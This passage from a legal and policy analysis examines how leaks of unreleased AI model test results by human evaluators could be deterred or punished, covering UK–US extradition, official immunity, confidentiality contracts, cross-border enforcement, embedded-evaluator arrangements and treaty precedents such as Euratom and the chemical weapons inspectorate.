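The Official Secrets Act does apply abroad, but mainly to British citizens and Crown servants. If a court reversed the two countries' roles, these would presumably become American citizens and officials, and the employee is neither. On that view, she might escape extradition even if the scores came from the US institute, though Britain could still try her in London for the same leak. Lloyd-Jones and Leggatt didn't have to decide how to transpose an offender's nationality or employer, so it remains uncertain whether a court would take that view.

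A spy would have less protection from extradition, because the trade secrets offence in the *National Security Act 2023* covers acts abroad when a British person or company holds the secret. The extradition test swaps the two countries, treating an American developer as a British one, so an evaluator in London who gave an American model's design to a foreign agency would probably meet it. So would one who hacked the developer's American servers, because the Computer Misuse Act covers attacks from abroad on computers in Britain.

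Gherson's *The potential imbalance between US and UK criminal jurisdictional reach* (2026) predicts that prosecutors will now rely on American servers, banks and messaging services to argue that conduct took place in the United States. The law firm, which defends people in extradition cases, thinks such links should count only when they are part of the alleged crime. Prosecutors could obviously make this argument about an evaluator who used an interface to a model on American servers. But the judgment also requires the person to be physically in the requesting state when she acts, so the argument should fail if the evaluator never left London.

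| What an evaluator does in London | Possible American offence | Does it probably satisfy dual criminality in Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reporter scores she was allowed to see | None that clearly fits | No |
| Sells those scores to a rival company | Section 1832, if there was an act in the United States | Doubtful |
| Hacks the developer's American servers and copies weights | Computer crime, and perhaps section 1832 | Yes |
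| Gives secret design details to a foreign agency at its request | Section 1831, if there was an act in the United States | Yes |

Even a case that passes the test can fail later. A British judge can refuse extradition if much of the conduct took place in the UK and a trial abroad would not be in the interests of justice. In 2018 the High Court blocked the extradition of Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government computers from his home in England. The court relied on this rule and on the risk to his health.

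The Crime and Policing Act 2026 doesn't change any of this. Its extradition section concerns people whom a foreign court has already convicted, and it doesn't amend section 137.

### Arrest in a third country

American prosecutors could also indict the employee in secret and wait for her to travel. Even if she avoided the United States, police in another country could arrest her at America's request, and that country's courts would apply their own extradition law.

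Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 after he travelled to Belgium to meet a GE Aviation engineer. American investigators believed he was trying to obtain the company's aircraft engine secrets. Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2021 of crimes that included conspiracy to commit economic espionage. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in late 2024.

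Xu was a spy who had recruited people to work for China, so his case is weak evidence of whether Belgium would surrender a British civil servant who talked to a reporter. But an indictment would restrict her life even if no country surrendered her, and an evaluator whose work depends on conferences and meetings in San Francisco would have good reason to fear one.

### Immunity for foreign officials

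International law gives officials two kinds of immunity from foreign courts. Heads of state and accredited diplomats have immunity because of their status while they hold office. Other officials have immunity only for acts they perform on the state's behalf, but it continues after they leave office. The London employee and a British tester on secondment to NIST could claim only this second, narrower kind, unless Britain had accredited the tester as a diplomat.

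In *Samantar v Yousuf* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign states from many lawsuits, doesn't cover individual officials. They have to claim immunity under common law, and judges traditionally consult the State Department on such claims. Mohamed Ali Samantar, a former Somali prime minister and defence minister, was living in Virginia when Somalis sued him over torture and killings by the armed forces, and he had relied on the Act in his defence. The State Department advised against immunity for him, and the lower courts rejected his claim.

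*Samantar* was a civil case, but a later case tested immunity from criminal charges. In 2019 American prosecutors accused Halkbank, a bank mostly owned by the Turkish state, of helping Iran evade sanctions. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act doesn't protect a state-owned company from prosecution either, and told the appeals court to reconsider whether the bank had immunity under common law. The appeals court rejected that defence in 2024 because the charges concerned commercial activity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2025.

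Halkbank lost its immunity claim but avoided a trial. In March 2026 it reached a deal that barred transactions benefiting Iran and required it to hire a compliance monitor, but involved no payment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026). In June prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges permanently. Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) reports that they cited foreign policy interests, including efforts to free hostages and resolve the conflict in Gaza. The judge dismissed the indictment on 17 June, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026).

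Halkbank's case suggests that diplomacy could protect a British official better than immunity would. In a criminal case the American government has already decided to prosecute, so it is unlikely to tell the judge that the defendant is immune. But it can drop the case when it wants something from the other state. Britain could ask it to do so as part of a wider negotiation over access to models.

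Neither case settles whether an official has immunity for a leak that her superiors had forbidden. Her lawyers could argue that she had the scores only because of her job, and that international law sometimes holds a state responsible when its officials exceed their orders. Prosecutors would reply that immunity protects the state's decisions, and Britain never decided to leak anything. The prosecutors have the better argument, because a rule that holds Britain responsible for a disobedient employee doesn't mean that the employee should escape punishment.

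The immunity also belongs to Britain, which can waive it. A government that wants to keep testing American models has little reason to claim immunity for an evaluator who has endangered its access. Britain would be more likely to claim immunity if she had acted on orders, for example by giving the developer's results to a British intelligence agency in breach of the testing agreement. The dispute would then be between the two governments, even if only she faced charges.

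### Bringing evaluators over and swearing them in

Extradition would matter less if the evaluator worked in the United States. The US Census Bureau, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, already gives outsiders working in the country access to confidential data. It can grant special sworn status to people who aren't its employees, such as university economists, so that they can help with its work.

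They swear to obey the same confidentiality rules as the Bureau's own staff. They may use the data only for statistical purposes, may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, and may not show individual records to anyone who hasn't taken the oath. A breach carries up to five years in prison and a fine. The offence also covers people who no longer have the status, so the duty lasts for life.

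Foreigners can qualify, but the Bureau's research data centres have required them to have lived in the United States for at least three of the previous five years, which makes background checks possible. Researchers generally work with the data in secure facilities, and Bureau staff check their results before anything leaves.

NIST can't give model testers the Census Bureau's special sworn status, because the law limits it to the Bureau's work. Congress would have to create a similar status for them. A foreign tester who leaked scores while in Maryland would then be breaking American law, and police could arrest her before she flew home. Checking everything she took out of the facility might prevent the leak.

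The residence rule would exclude most of the UK institute's staff. A tester who came for two weeks before a release couldn't meet it, and neither could one on a year's secondment unless she had lived in the United States before. Congress could accept a British security clearance instead, since the purpose of the rule is to make vetting possible. But the UK institute would still give up some of its independence in return for access, because the tests would take place in an American facility, on American terms, and colleagues in London might never see enough of the results to check them.

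After the tester goes home, the oath still binds her under American law but is much harder to enforce. The law that punishes leaks of census data has no clause on acts abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023) explains that whether a criminal statute applies abroad generally depends on what Congress intended, which can be implied. In *United States v Bowman* (1922), the Supreme Court found that intention implied in a law against defrauding the government. Three of the four defendants were American. The fourth was British, and the Court declined to consider whether there was jurisdiction over him until he was caught.

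If the sworn tester leaked from London, a British judge would apply the mirror-image test again, because she acted outside the United States. If she leaked in Maryland and then flew home, the easier test would apply, and the Fraud Act's limits on acts abroad would no longer matter. The prosecution would still have to describe conduct that is a crime in England, and an American oath doesn't make information property under English law.

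### What a new evaluator statute could add

Congress could fix most of the weaknesses in the American charge. A new law could protect test results regardless of who owns them and drop the requirement that someone else benefit. It could also apply to anyone who accepts access to an unreleased model on stated terms, wherever the disclosure happens. An evaluator who had signed those terms would find it hard to argue that she had no warning or no connection to the United States. The maximum sentence would have to be at least 12 months to meet the British threshold for extradition.

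Under such a law, the London employee could no longer safely visit the United States, and she might avoid any country likely to extradite her. These travel risks are a deterrent, especially for testers who expect to work for American companies later.

But Congress can't authorize American police to arrest the employee in London or make what she did a crime in Britain. A British judge would still apply the mirror-image test, which Lloyd-Jones and Leggatt base on the principle that Britain should "accord to other states the jurisdiction which we claim for ourselves but no more". She could be extradited only if Parliament also made it a crime for foreign evaluators to leak British developers' secrets abroad. Such a law would probably let Britain prosecute her itself, and a judge might then prefer a trial in London.

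American officials could also be prosecuted if other countries passed such a law. If France passed the same statute to protect Mistral, a tester from NIST who leaked a French model's scores in Maryland could face arrest on her next trip to Paris.

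## Contracts, civil claims and withdrawal of access

After the London leak, the developer could sue the employee in her own city without waiting for prosecutors or an extradition hearing, but she could pay only a tiny part of what the leak might cost. A contract that makes the institute responsible for its staff's leaks would protect the developer better. The developer can also stop supplying models at any time.

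### Who promises what

A contract normally binds only the people and organisations that agree to it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI reproduces parts of its agreements with private testers. The testing firm promises to keep OpenAI's information secret and to take all reasonably necessary steps to protect it. Its employees aren't parties to the agreement, so the firm has to put matching duties into their employment contracts.

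A government institute that signed similar terms would have to do the same. But if it promised only to take reasonable care, it could defend itself by showing that it had vetted its staff and logged their access. English law doesn't always hold an employer liable for what a rogue employee does. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't liable when an auditor with a grudge posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. A developer should therefore ask the institute to promise that none of its staff will disclose the results, and to accept liability if one does.

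OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes the tester's own work product, the outputs of non-public models, and whatever the tester learns about the company's business and technology. Under such a definition, the London scores would be confidential even though the UK institute had measured them. The agreement's terms are also confidential, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about what testers sign.

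Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. They must keep the information secret for two years, or for as long as it remains a trade secret. One excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the version of a model that OpenAI has made generally available, but not results from other versions. The London employee tested a version without safeguards, which would never go on sale. Under that excerpt, her scores would stay confidential after release day unless they had become public another way.

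The agreements also let testers disclose information when a law or court order requires it, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would cover a freedom of information request that an institute had to answer, but not a voluntary warning to a government. A private firm that discovered a dangerous capability might therefore need OpenAI's consent before telling the UK institute. A better clause would name the government bodies that testers may warn and the kinds of danger they may report.

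Whistleblowing law overrides some contract terms. In Britain, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a disclosure that the law protects, but the law protects disclosures to newspapers only in narrow circumstances. American trade secret law protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agreements preserve whistleblowing rights and protect evaluators from liability for testing within the agreed scope.

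### Suing the employee without a contract

The London employee signed nothing with the developer, but English judges impose a duty of confidence on people who receive information they know is confidential. The developer could sue her for breaking that duty. It could also sue the newspaper if the paper knew where the scores had come from.

Both could argue that publication was in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal allowed the *Daily Express* to publish internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a company's breath-testing machines, which the police were using to convict drivers. Two former employees had given the documents to the press. The London employee also leaked test results on a product that could harm the public, but nobody outside the developer and its testers could use the model yet, whereas courts were already relying on the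 breath tests. A judge might ask why she hadn't gone to a minister first.

### Courts, injunctions and agreed damages

The contract excerpts OpenAI has published contain no clauses on governing law, courts, injunctions or agreed damages. The full contracts presumably include such clauses, which matter most when the tester is abroad.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. If the developer heard about the leak before publication, a High Court judge in London could, within hours, order the employee and the newspaper not to disclose the information. Disobeying the order would be contempt of court, so a civil claim could lead to up to two years in prison even though the leak itself was probably not a crime. Human rights law makes such orders harder to get against the press, because the developer generally has to show that it would probably win at trial.

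A Californian injunction would be much less useful, because English common law enforces foreign judgments only if they are for a fixed sum of money. An American developer with testers in London should therefore choose English courts in its contract, or at least reserve the right to seek injunctions there. It could still choose Californian law to govern the contract, but the English judge might then need expert evidence on that law, which would slow the case.

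If the scores have already come out, the developer can claim damages but may struggle to prove how much it lost from early publication. A contract can fix the sum in advance, but English courts refuse to enforce a clause that is a penalty. Under the modern test, set by the Supreme Court in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a clause is a penalty if it makes the party who breaks the contract suffer a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in having the contract performed.

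Talal Makdessi sold a controlling stake in his advertising business and then broke a promise not to compete with it. The Court upheld contract terms under which he lost later payments that could have reached $44 million. In a case decided at the same time, it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, even though the overstay had caused the operator no direct loss. A developer can therefore have a legitimate interest in secrecy that goes beyond the loss it can prove.

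A flat charge of £50 million for any leak by a civil servant would almost certainly fail this test. A schedule of charges would have a better chance if it set a modest sum for a score leaked a week before release, a larger sum for details of safeguards and the largest for model weights. The Court was more willing to trust terms negotiated by well-advised parties of similar bargaining power. Small testing firms can rarely negotiate with a developer on equal terms, so a judge may examine their contracts more critically.

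### Collecting across borders

The developer could avoid some of the problems with foreign judgments by agreeing to arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges. More than 170 states belong to the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. The losing party can resist enforcement only on limited grounds, such as an invalid agreement, an unfair hearing or a conflict with public policy, and the court can't reconsider who was right. Arbitration is also usually private, so the developer doesn't have to discuss its secrets in open court.

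But arbitrators have power only over people and firms that have agreed to arbitrate. They could decide a claim against a testing firm, but not one against the newspaper or an employee who had signed nothing. English courts can help an arbitration by ordering outsiders to preserve evidence, and the Arbitration Act 2025 confirmed this power.

Treaties on court judgments cover fewer countries than the New York Convention does.

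| Treaty | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Convention on arbitration awards (1958) | In force | In force in all member states | In force |
| Hague Convention on exclusive choice of court (2005) | In force | In force | Signed, not ratified |
| Hague Convention on foreign judgments (2019) | In force since July 2025 | In force since September 2023, without Denmark | Signed, not ratified |

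Because the United States hasn't ratified the 2019 Convention, a developer that won in California would have to bring a new claim in England to collect. Under common law, the English court would enforce the judgment only if the defendant had been in California when the case began, had taken part in it or had agreed to the Californian court's jurisdiction. The London employee had done none of these, so a Californian judgment against her would be unenforceable in England. English courts also refuse to enforce multiplied damages, which could affect American trade secret awards because they can include a punitive sum of up to twice the actual loss.

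Judgments are easier to enforce between Britain and the EU. If a French testing firm agreed that only English courts could hear disputes, French courts would generally have to enforce the resulting judgment under the 2005 Convention. The 2019 Convention covers many other civil judgments in cases that began after it took effect between the two states, but it excludes interim injunctions and intellectual property. A defendant might argue that trade secrets are intellectual property, so the developer would be safer suing for breach of contract.

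### *Spycatcher* and the New Zealand soldier

A court may dismiss a foreign government's claim to protect its secrets on a ground that doesn't apply to a company. Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, moved to Tasmania and wrote a memoir called *Spycatcher*. The British government sued in Australia to stop its publication, relying on the duties of secrecy he had owed as an officer. In 1988 Australia's High Court dismissed the claim. It held that Australian courts don't enforce a foreign state's governmental interests, meaning those that arise from powers only governments have. Keeping an intelligence service's secrets was such an interest, whether Britain called its claim breach of contract or breach of confidence.

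The later case concerned a New Zealander, known in court as R, who had served in the SAS, a British special forces regiment. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence told special forces soldiers to sign a confidentiality contract or return to ordinary units. R signed, left the army, went home and wrote a memoir. When the British government sued him in New Zealand, he argued that the contract didn't bind him.

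The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, upheld the contract in 2003. The judges found no duress, because the Ministry was entitled to move him to another unit and had good reason to demand secrecy. They also found no undue influence, and found that the Ministry had given him something in return for his promise by letting him stay. New Zealand's Court of Appeal had earlier declined to ban the book but had allowed Britain to claim damages and his profits.

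The cases came out differently because the courts answered different questions. The High Court asked whose interest the claim served, and refused to enforce it after finding that the interest was governmental. The Privy Council asked whether R had made a valid contract, so its reasoning dealt with duress, undue influence and the exchange of promises rather than whether a court should protect a foreign state's secrets. The New Zealand case therefore didn't reject the *Spycatcher* rule. An Australian court might still have refused to enforce R's contract, since the High Court looked at the interest behind a claim rather than its legal label.

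In the London leak case, the developer should be the one to sue, because it would be protecting its own commercial interests, which the *Spycatcher* rule doesn't cover. If the US government sued the employee in London over classified results, she could rely on a similar English rule, which the Court of Appeal used in *Mbasogo v Logo* (2006) to dismiss a claim by Equatorial Guinea and its president over a failed coup.

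R's case also suggests that an institute can tell its staff to sign a confidentiality contract or leave the testing team. It should let them consult a lawyer first. One of the five judges, Lord Scott, would have released R from his contract because R had signed it without legal advice.

### Suing a foreign institute

The UK institute is part of a British government department, and British law lets people sue the government for breach of contract. An American developer could therefore sue the department in London without having to overcome state immunity.

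In California, the developer would need an exception to immunity under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. The most promising exception covers commercial activity, which courts judge by the nature of the state's act rather than its purpose. In *Argentina v Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds, even though it did so to stabilise its currency. Private firms also sign confidentiality agreements and test models, so a testing agreement is probably commercial. The British government would reply that judging threats to national security is a job for governments.

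Because the leak happened in London, the developer would also have to show that it had a "direct effect" in the United States. Lost profits in California might not be enough on their own. The developer would have a better argument if the institute had promised to do something in California, such as deliver its results there.

A written waiver would remove most of this uncertainty. It should cover immunity from suit and immunity from seizure of property separately, because a state that accepts a lawsuit does not automatically agree to let the winner seize its property. Even with a full waiver, American courts could generally seize only property that the foreign state used commercially in the United States, and they could not seize its embassies. An agreement to arbitrate can serve a similar purpose, because American courts can enforce many of the resulting awards against foreign states. Neither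 step affects an official's own immunity from prosecution.

Britain would probably pay a judgment without anyone seizing its property, so a waiver would mainly save time and argument. The Treasury might accept a waiver more readily if the contract capped the department's liability.

### What the threat of damages is worth

Before leaking, someone who thought only about money would consider the chance that investigators would trace the leak to her, the chance that the developer would then win and enforce a judgment, and how much the developer could collect.

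Expected penalty = chance of attribution × chance of enforcement × recoverable assets

A claimant can't recover more than the court awards or more than the defendant has. The table uses invented figures for a leak that costs the developer £100 million.

| Defendant | Attribution | Enforcement | Recoverable assets | Expected penalty | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with savings | 50% | 50% | £200,000 | £50,000 | 0.05% |
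| Small testing firm | 50% | 80% | £2 million | £800,000 | 0.8% |
| Testing firm with a £10 million bond | 50% | 95% | £10 million | £4.75 million | 4.75% |

Raising the agreed damages from £1 million to £10 million would not increase the employee's expected penalty, because she has only £200,000. If the institute gave each tester a slightly different copy of the results, it might trace a leak 90% of the time. Her expected penalty would then rise to £90,000, which is still less than a thousandth of the developer's loss.

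Whether damages deter a leak depends on what the leaker expects to gain, although the developer's loss is the right comparison for compensation. The London employee gained no money, and the prospect of losing her savings and career might well have stopped her. A tester offered £1 million by a rival would consider an expected penalty of £50,000 small by comparison. Damages therefore deter careless firms and most unpaid leakers reasonably well, but they are a poor deterrent to people who sell secrets.

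### Bonds and insurance

Under a bond, a bank promises in advance to pay the developer if the tester breaks the agreement, so the developer doesn't have to look for the tester's assets in another country. But the bank will usually want security from the tester, and a small nonprofit can't set aside £10 million. If the bank had to pay whenever the developer asked, the developer could also use the bond to punish the tester for a critical report. Requiring an arbitrator to find a breach before the bank pays would prevent that, but would cause some delay.

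Insurance spreads the cost of leaks across many testers. A policy can protect a firm when a dishonest employee leaks secrets, but it won't normally protect that employee. Insurers often exclude sums that a firm owes only because of a contract, so damages set in the contract may need special cover. Insurers may also have little evidence for setting premiums, since nobody knows how often evaluators leak secrets. A useful policy would have lower premiums for firms that restrict and log their staff's access.

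British government departments generally cover their own losses instead of buying insurance. The UK institute could promise to cover the developer's losses from a leak up to a limit (an indemnity), and taxpayers would then bear that cost.

### Cutting off access

The developer can stop giving the institute access without going to court. It doesn't have to prove a loss or identify the leaker, as long as it knows roughly where the leak came from. If the model runs on the developer's servers, as in the London leak case, the developer can disable the institute's accounts in minutes.

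The threat of losing access is serious for an institute whose work depends on new models, as the White House's request to withhold them from British testers showed in 2026. The leaker's colleagues would lose access too, so they have good reason to report careless behaviour. A claim for damages could not give a whole team that incentive.

Cutting off access doesn't compensate the developer, undo the leak or deter an employee who is about to resign. The developer would also lose an outside check that might have found a serious flaw before criminals did. A contract could provide for narrower steps first, such as excluding the suspected person and then suspending the project, with all access ended only after serious or repeated breaches.

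### Leaving less to leak

The developer can also limit what evaluators can disclose. Charnock and colleagues list possible controls, including company-managed devices, activity logs, limited sessions, supervised access and bans on offsite copies. These work best against the loss of documents and weights, but a tester can still remember a score and disclose it.

The US institute is researching methods that would reveal even less. In March 2026 it signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on private data held by different organisations. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. They will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets a researcher send code to the organisation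 that holds the data. That organisation can inspect the code, run it on its own machines and release only approved results. A foreign institute could then receive a few scores instead of copies of sensitive files.

The agreement is for research, so it isn't evidence that the method already works for the strongest models. The method also suits planned tests better than open-ended ones. A red team often has to read one answer before it can think of the next question, and a developer that approves every request learns how the team works.

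Developers can also keep files from leaving by having testers work in their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessors have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. In November six people from Apollo Research, a testing firm founded in London, began a similar but more restricted four-month project inside OpenAI, according to the firm's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

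Testers inside a company overhear things, and they take what they know to their next job. Developers and evaluators have discussed having company staff watch testers and barring testers from working inside two developers at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator joins the developer or one of its competitors. California voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job, even those signed elsewhere, so a cooling-off clause may be hard to enforce there. English courts enforce such clauses if they are reasonable.

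### Unwelcome findings

Developers can withdraw access from evaluators who criticize them as well as those who leak, or not invite the critics back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that the nonprofit's need for good relations with companies influenced which redactions it contested. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later investigated an OpenAI incident. Reuters reports that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders affected how the two wrote and redacted their report, though they stood by its findings.

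A company that controls access doesn't need to make explicit threats to put pressure on evaluators, because they already know it could withdraw that access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a few companies. A secrecy clause gives these companies more power, because a company whose approval is required for every publication can delay or weaken a critical report without withdrawing access.

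In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter that proposed remedies, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the companies, keep editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements.
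3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements, and may redact only for a limited time and to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive a dispute.
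5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

The fourth condition answers the objection most directly, but it is the hardest to enforce because a company can nearly always give another reason for ending a project, such as cost or security. Having several evaluators helps, because dismissing one would be more awkward for the company if the others had reached the same conclusion. A government institute already meets the funding condition, since taxpayers pay for it, but it can still lose access.

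Developers have accepted parts of the list. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. But Anthropic's newer evaluators start at a lower tier, where they need its approval to publish. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is stricter on one point. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, under a term quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm. In many cases OpenAI also approves the assessment teams' members and chooses which staff they meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

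A contract could do more to separate leaks from criticism. It could let the developer suspend access as soon as it suspects a leak, but require it to give written reasons. The developer would then have to restore access unless an arbitrator found a breach within, say, two weeks. The contract could also let the evaluator announce the suspension and the reasons for it. An honest developer would give up little, because it could still stop a real leak immediately.

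Such a clause would protect an evaluator only until the agreement expired. After that, the law could make outside scrutiny harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. But because the developer hires the auditor, it could replace one whose findings it disliked.

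## Treaties under which each state punishes its own evaluators

American prosecutors would struggle to bring the London employee to trial, but British police could arrest her the same day if Britain had a law against what she did. Two states can therefore agree that each will punish people under its own jurisdiction who leak the other's secrets. Britain then doesn't have to extradite her, and no English court has to enforce a Californian judgment. Governments already use versions of this approach for nuclear research, military secrets, chemical weapons inspections and company audits.

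### Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty

Six European states founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together. Their officials and scientists would learn one another's secrets, so the founders included a duty of secrecy in the founding treaty. Article 194 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) applies this duty to Euratom's own staff and anyone else whose "public or private relations" with its institutions or installations give them access to protected information. A contractor's technician owes the same duty as a civil servant, and the duty continues after their jobs end.

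Each member state must treat a breach as an offence against its own secrecy rules, "both as to merits and jurisdiction", a technique lawyers call assimilation. It must define the crime as it does for its own secrets, and apply the same rules about where and by whom the crime can be committed. If Italy punishes Italians who leak Italian secrets while abroad, it must also punish them for leaking Euratom secrets abroad.

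Article 194 also removes much of the home state's discretion. The home state must "prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction who commits such an infringement" if another member state concerned or the European Commission requests it. Suppose a Belgian engineer learns classified French information at a joint reactor and gives it to a newspaper in Brussels. If France asks, Belgium has to prosecute him. If Belgium refuses, France or the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine a state that ignores its judgments.

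For Britain's entry into Euratom in 1973, Parliament created a separate offence of leaking Euratom's classified information rather than relying on existing secrecy law. The offence, in section 11 of the European Communities Act 1972, applied to people of any nationality and to leaks anywhere in the world. Britain left Euratom in 2020 and repealed the Act, but the offence is still a precedent for this kind of legislation.

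Legal writers usually cite Article 194 as an early example of assimilation, along with a similar rule about witnesses who lie to the Court of Justice. No prosecution under Article 194 is well known, perhaps because Euratom had few secrets to leak. Euratom's security regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, covers only information under two articles of the treaty, which concern research results and patents with a bearing on defence. Article 194 is therefore good evidence that states will promise to prosecute for one another, but almost no evidence about whether they would do it.

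### Agreements on classified information

Most governments that exchange military or intelligence secrets have a weaker arrangement, in which the receiving government promises to protect the other's information about as well as its own, to ask before passing it on, and to investigate if it leaks, but not to prosecute anyone.

The 2007 agreement between the United States and Japan, *Security Measures For The Protection Of Classified Military Information* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), is typical. The recipient must give the information "a degree of protection substantially equivalent" to the sender's. It needs the sender's written approval to release the information to a third country or use it for a new purpose. Staff and contractors need both a security clearance and a reason to see the information. If information leaks or may have leaked, the recipient must tell the sender immediately,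 investigate, and report its findings and the steps it took to prevent another leak. Each side's security officials can visit the other to check that the information is protected.

Britain and the EU have a similar agreement, the Council of the European Union's *Security Procedures for Exchanging and Protecting Classified Information* (2021). Under its rule of "originator consent", the side that provided the information decides who else may have it. Even a contractor can't see it without the provider's written permission. The agreement covers the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, so the UK institute could probably use it now to send classified test results to that office. If the two sides disagree about what the agreement requires, they consult each other rather than go to court. The agreement doesn't require either side to share anything.

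These agreements resemble one another because governments copy them. During the Brexit negotiations, the UK government's *Technical Note* (2018) cited the EU's agreements with Canada and the United States as precedents. Britain and France also accept each other's personnel clearances under their agreement, according to the UK government. Britain's agreement with Luxembourg defines a security incident as any unlawful act or omission that "may result" in disclosure (UK government, 2016), so an act can count even if nothing is disclosed. Some of the Network's members outside the Five Eyes also have such agreements. Japan, for example, has one with Britain (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Security of Information*).

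For AI testing, the main weakness of these agreements is that they protect only information that a government has classified. A developer can't gain that protection by marking its own model's scores "Secret". The agreement between the United States and Japan is narrower still and covers only classified information related to defence. In Britain, classifying information doesn't by itself make leaking it a crime, because the Official Secrets Act protects only the subjects it lists.

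Japan provides the best evidence that a home state will punish its own official for leaking an ally's secrets. In January 2007 Japanese police found data on Aegis, the American missile defence system fitted to Japanese destroyers, at the home of a naval petty officer. Investigators traced the leak to a lieutenant commander. Japan prosecuted him under a 1954 law that protects defence secrets supplied by the United States, and in 2008 a court gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years.

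That charge and the conviction relied on an old criminal law that Japan had written to protect American secrets. The 2007 agreement played no part. The United States had been pressing Japan to sign it since 2005, according to Dawn's *Japan, US sign defence secret deal*, but the two governments concluded it seven months after the police found the data. Without the criminal law, a promise of equivalent protection would have been worth much less.

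### Chemical weapons inspectors

Chemical weapons inspectors have a job more like a model evaluator's. They come from many countries, enter commercial factories as well as military sites, and see trade secrets while they look for something dangerous. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

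The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids staff to disclose confidential information, even after they leave. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see information about places under that state's control. Inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see.

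National courts can't try an inspector who breaks these rules unless the OPCW's Director-General waives the immunity that staff have for their official acts. The Director-General can do this after a serious breach, but OPCW (2017) restricts waivers to cases in which investigators have established who was responsible and the leak has caused damage, and the inspector can appeal. After a waiver, a member state "should" start proceedings if the Director-General or the injured state asks. But the policy doesn't oblige states to create any particular offence, and each state decides whether its law applies.

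The drafters knew about this gap. Before the treaty took effect, the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW listed national prosecutions after a waiver, and compensation for leaks, as matters for further discussion. Under the annex, the OPCW itself isn't liable for its staff's breaches. A 20-member commission tries to mediate disputes between the OPCW and a state over leaks, but if mediation fails, it can only make recommendations.

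Congress filled much of the gap for American companies. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*), a current or former American official who knowingly leaks a company's confidential information from the inspections can go to prison for up to five years. Congress extended the rule to OPCW staff, but they still have immunity and are hard to arrest abroad.

More unusually, the compensation rules let a company sue the US government for the loss of its secrets. Once the company has produced enough evidence that an inspector leaked them, the government has to disprove the claim (U.S. Code). If the government has to pay, it tries to recover the money. A foreign inspector responsible for the loss faces at least ten years of sanctions, including blocked assets. The inspector and his or her spouse and minor children can also lose the right to enter the United States. A foreign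 government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, unless the president waives them. The company never has to collect from someone in another country, which an American AI developer would have trouble doing after the London leak.

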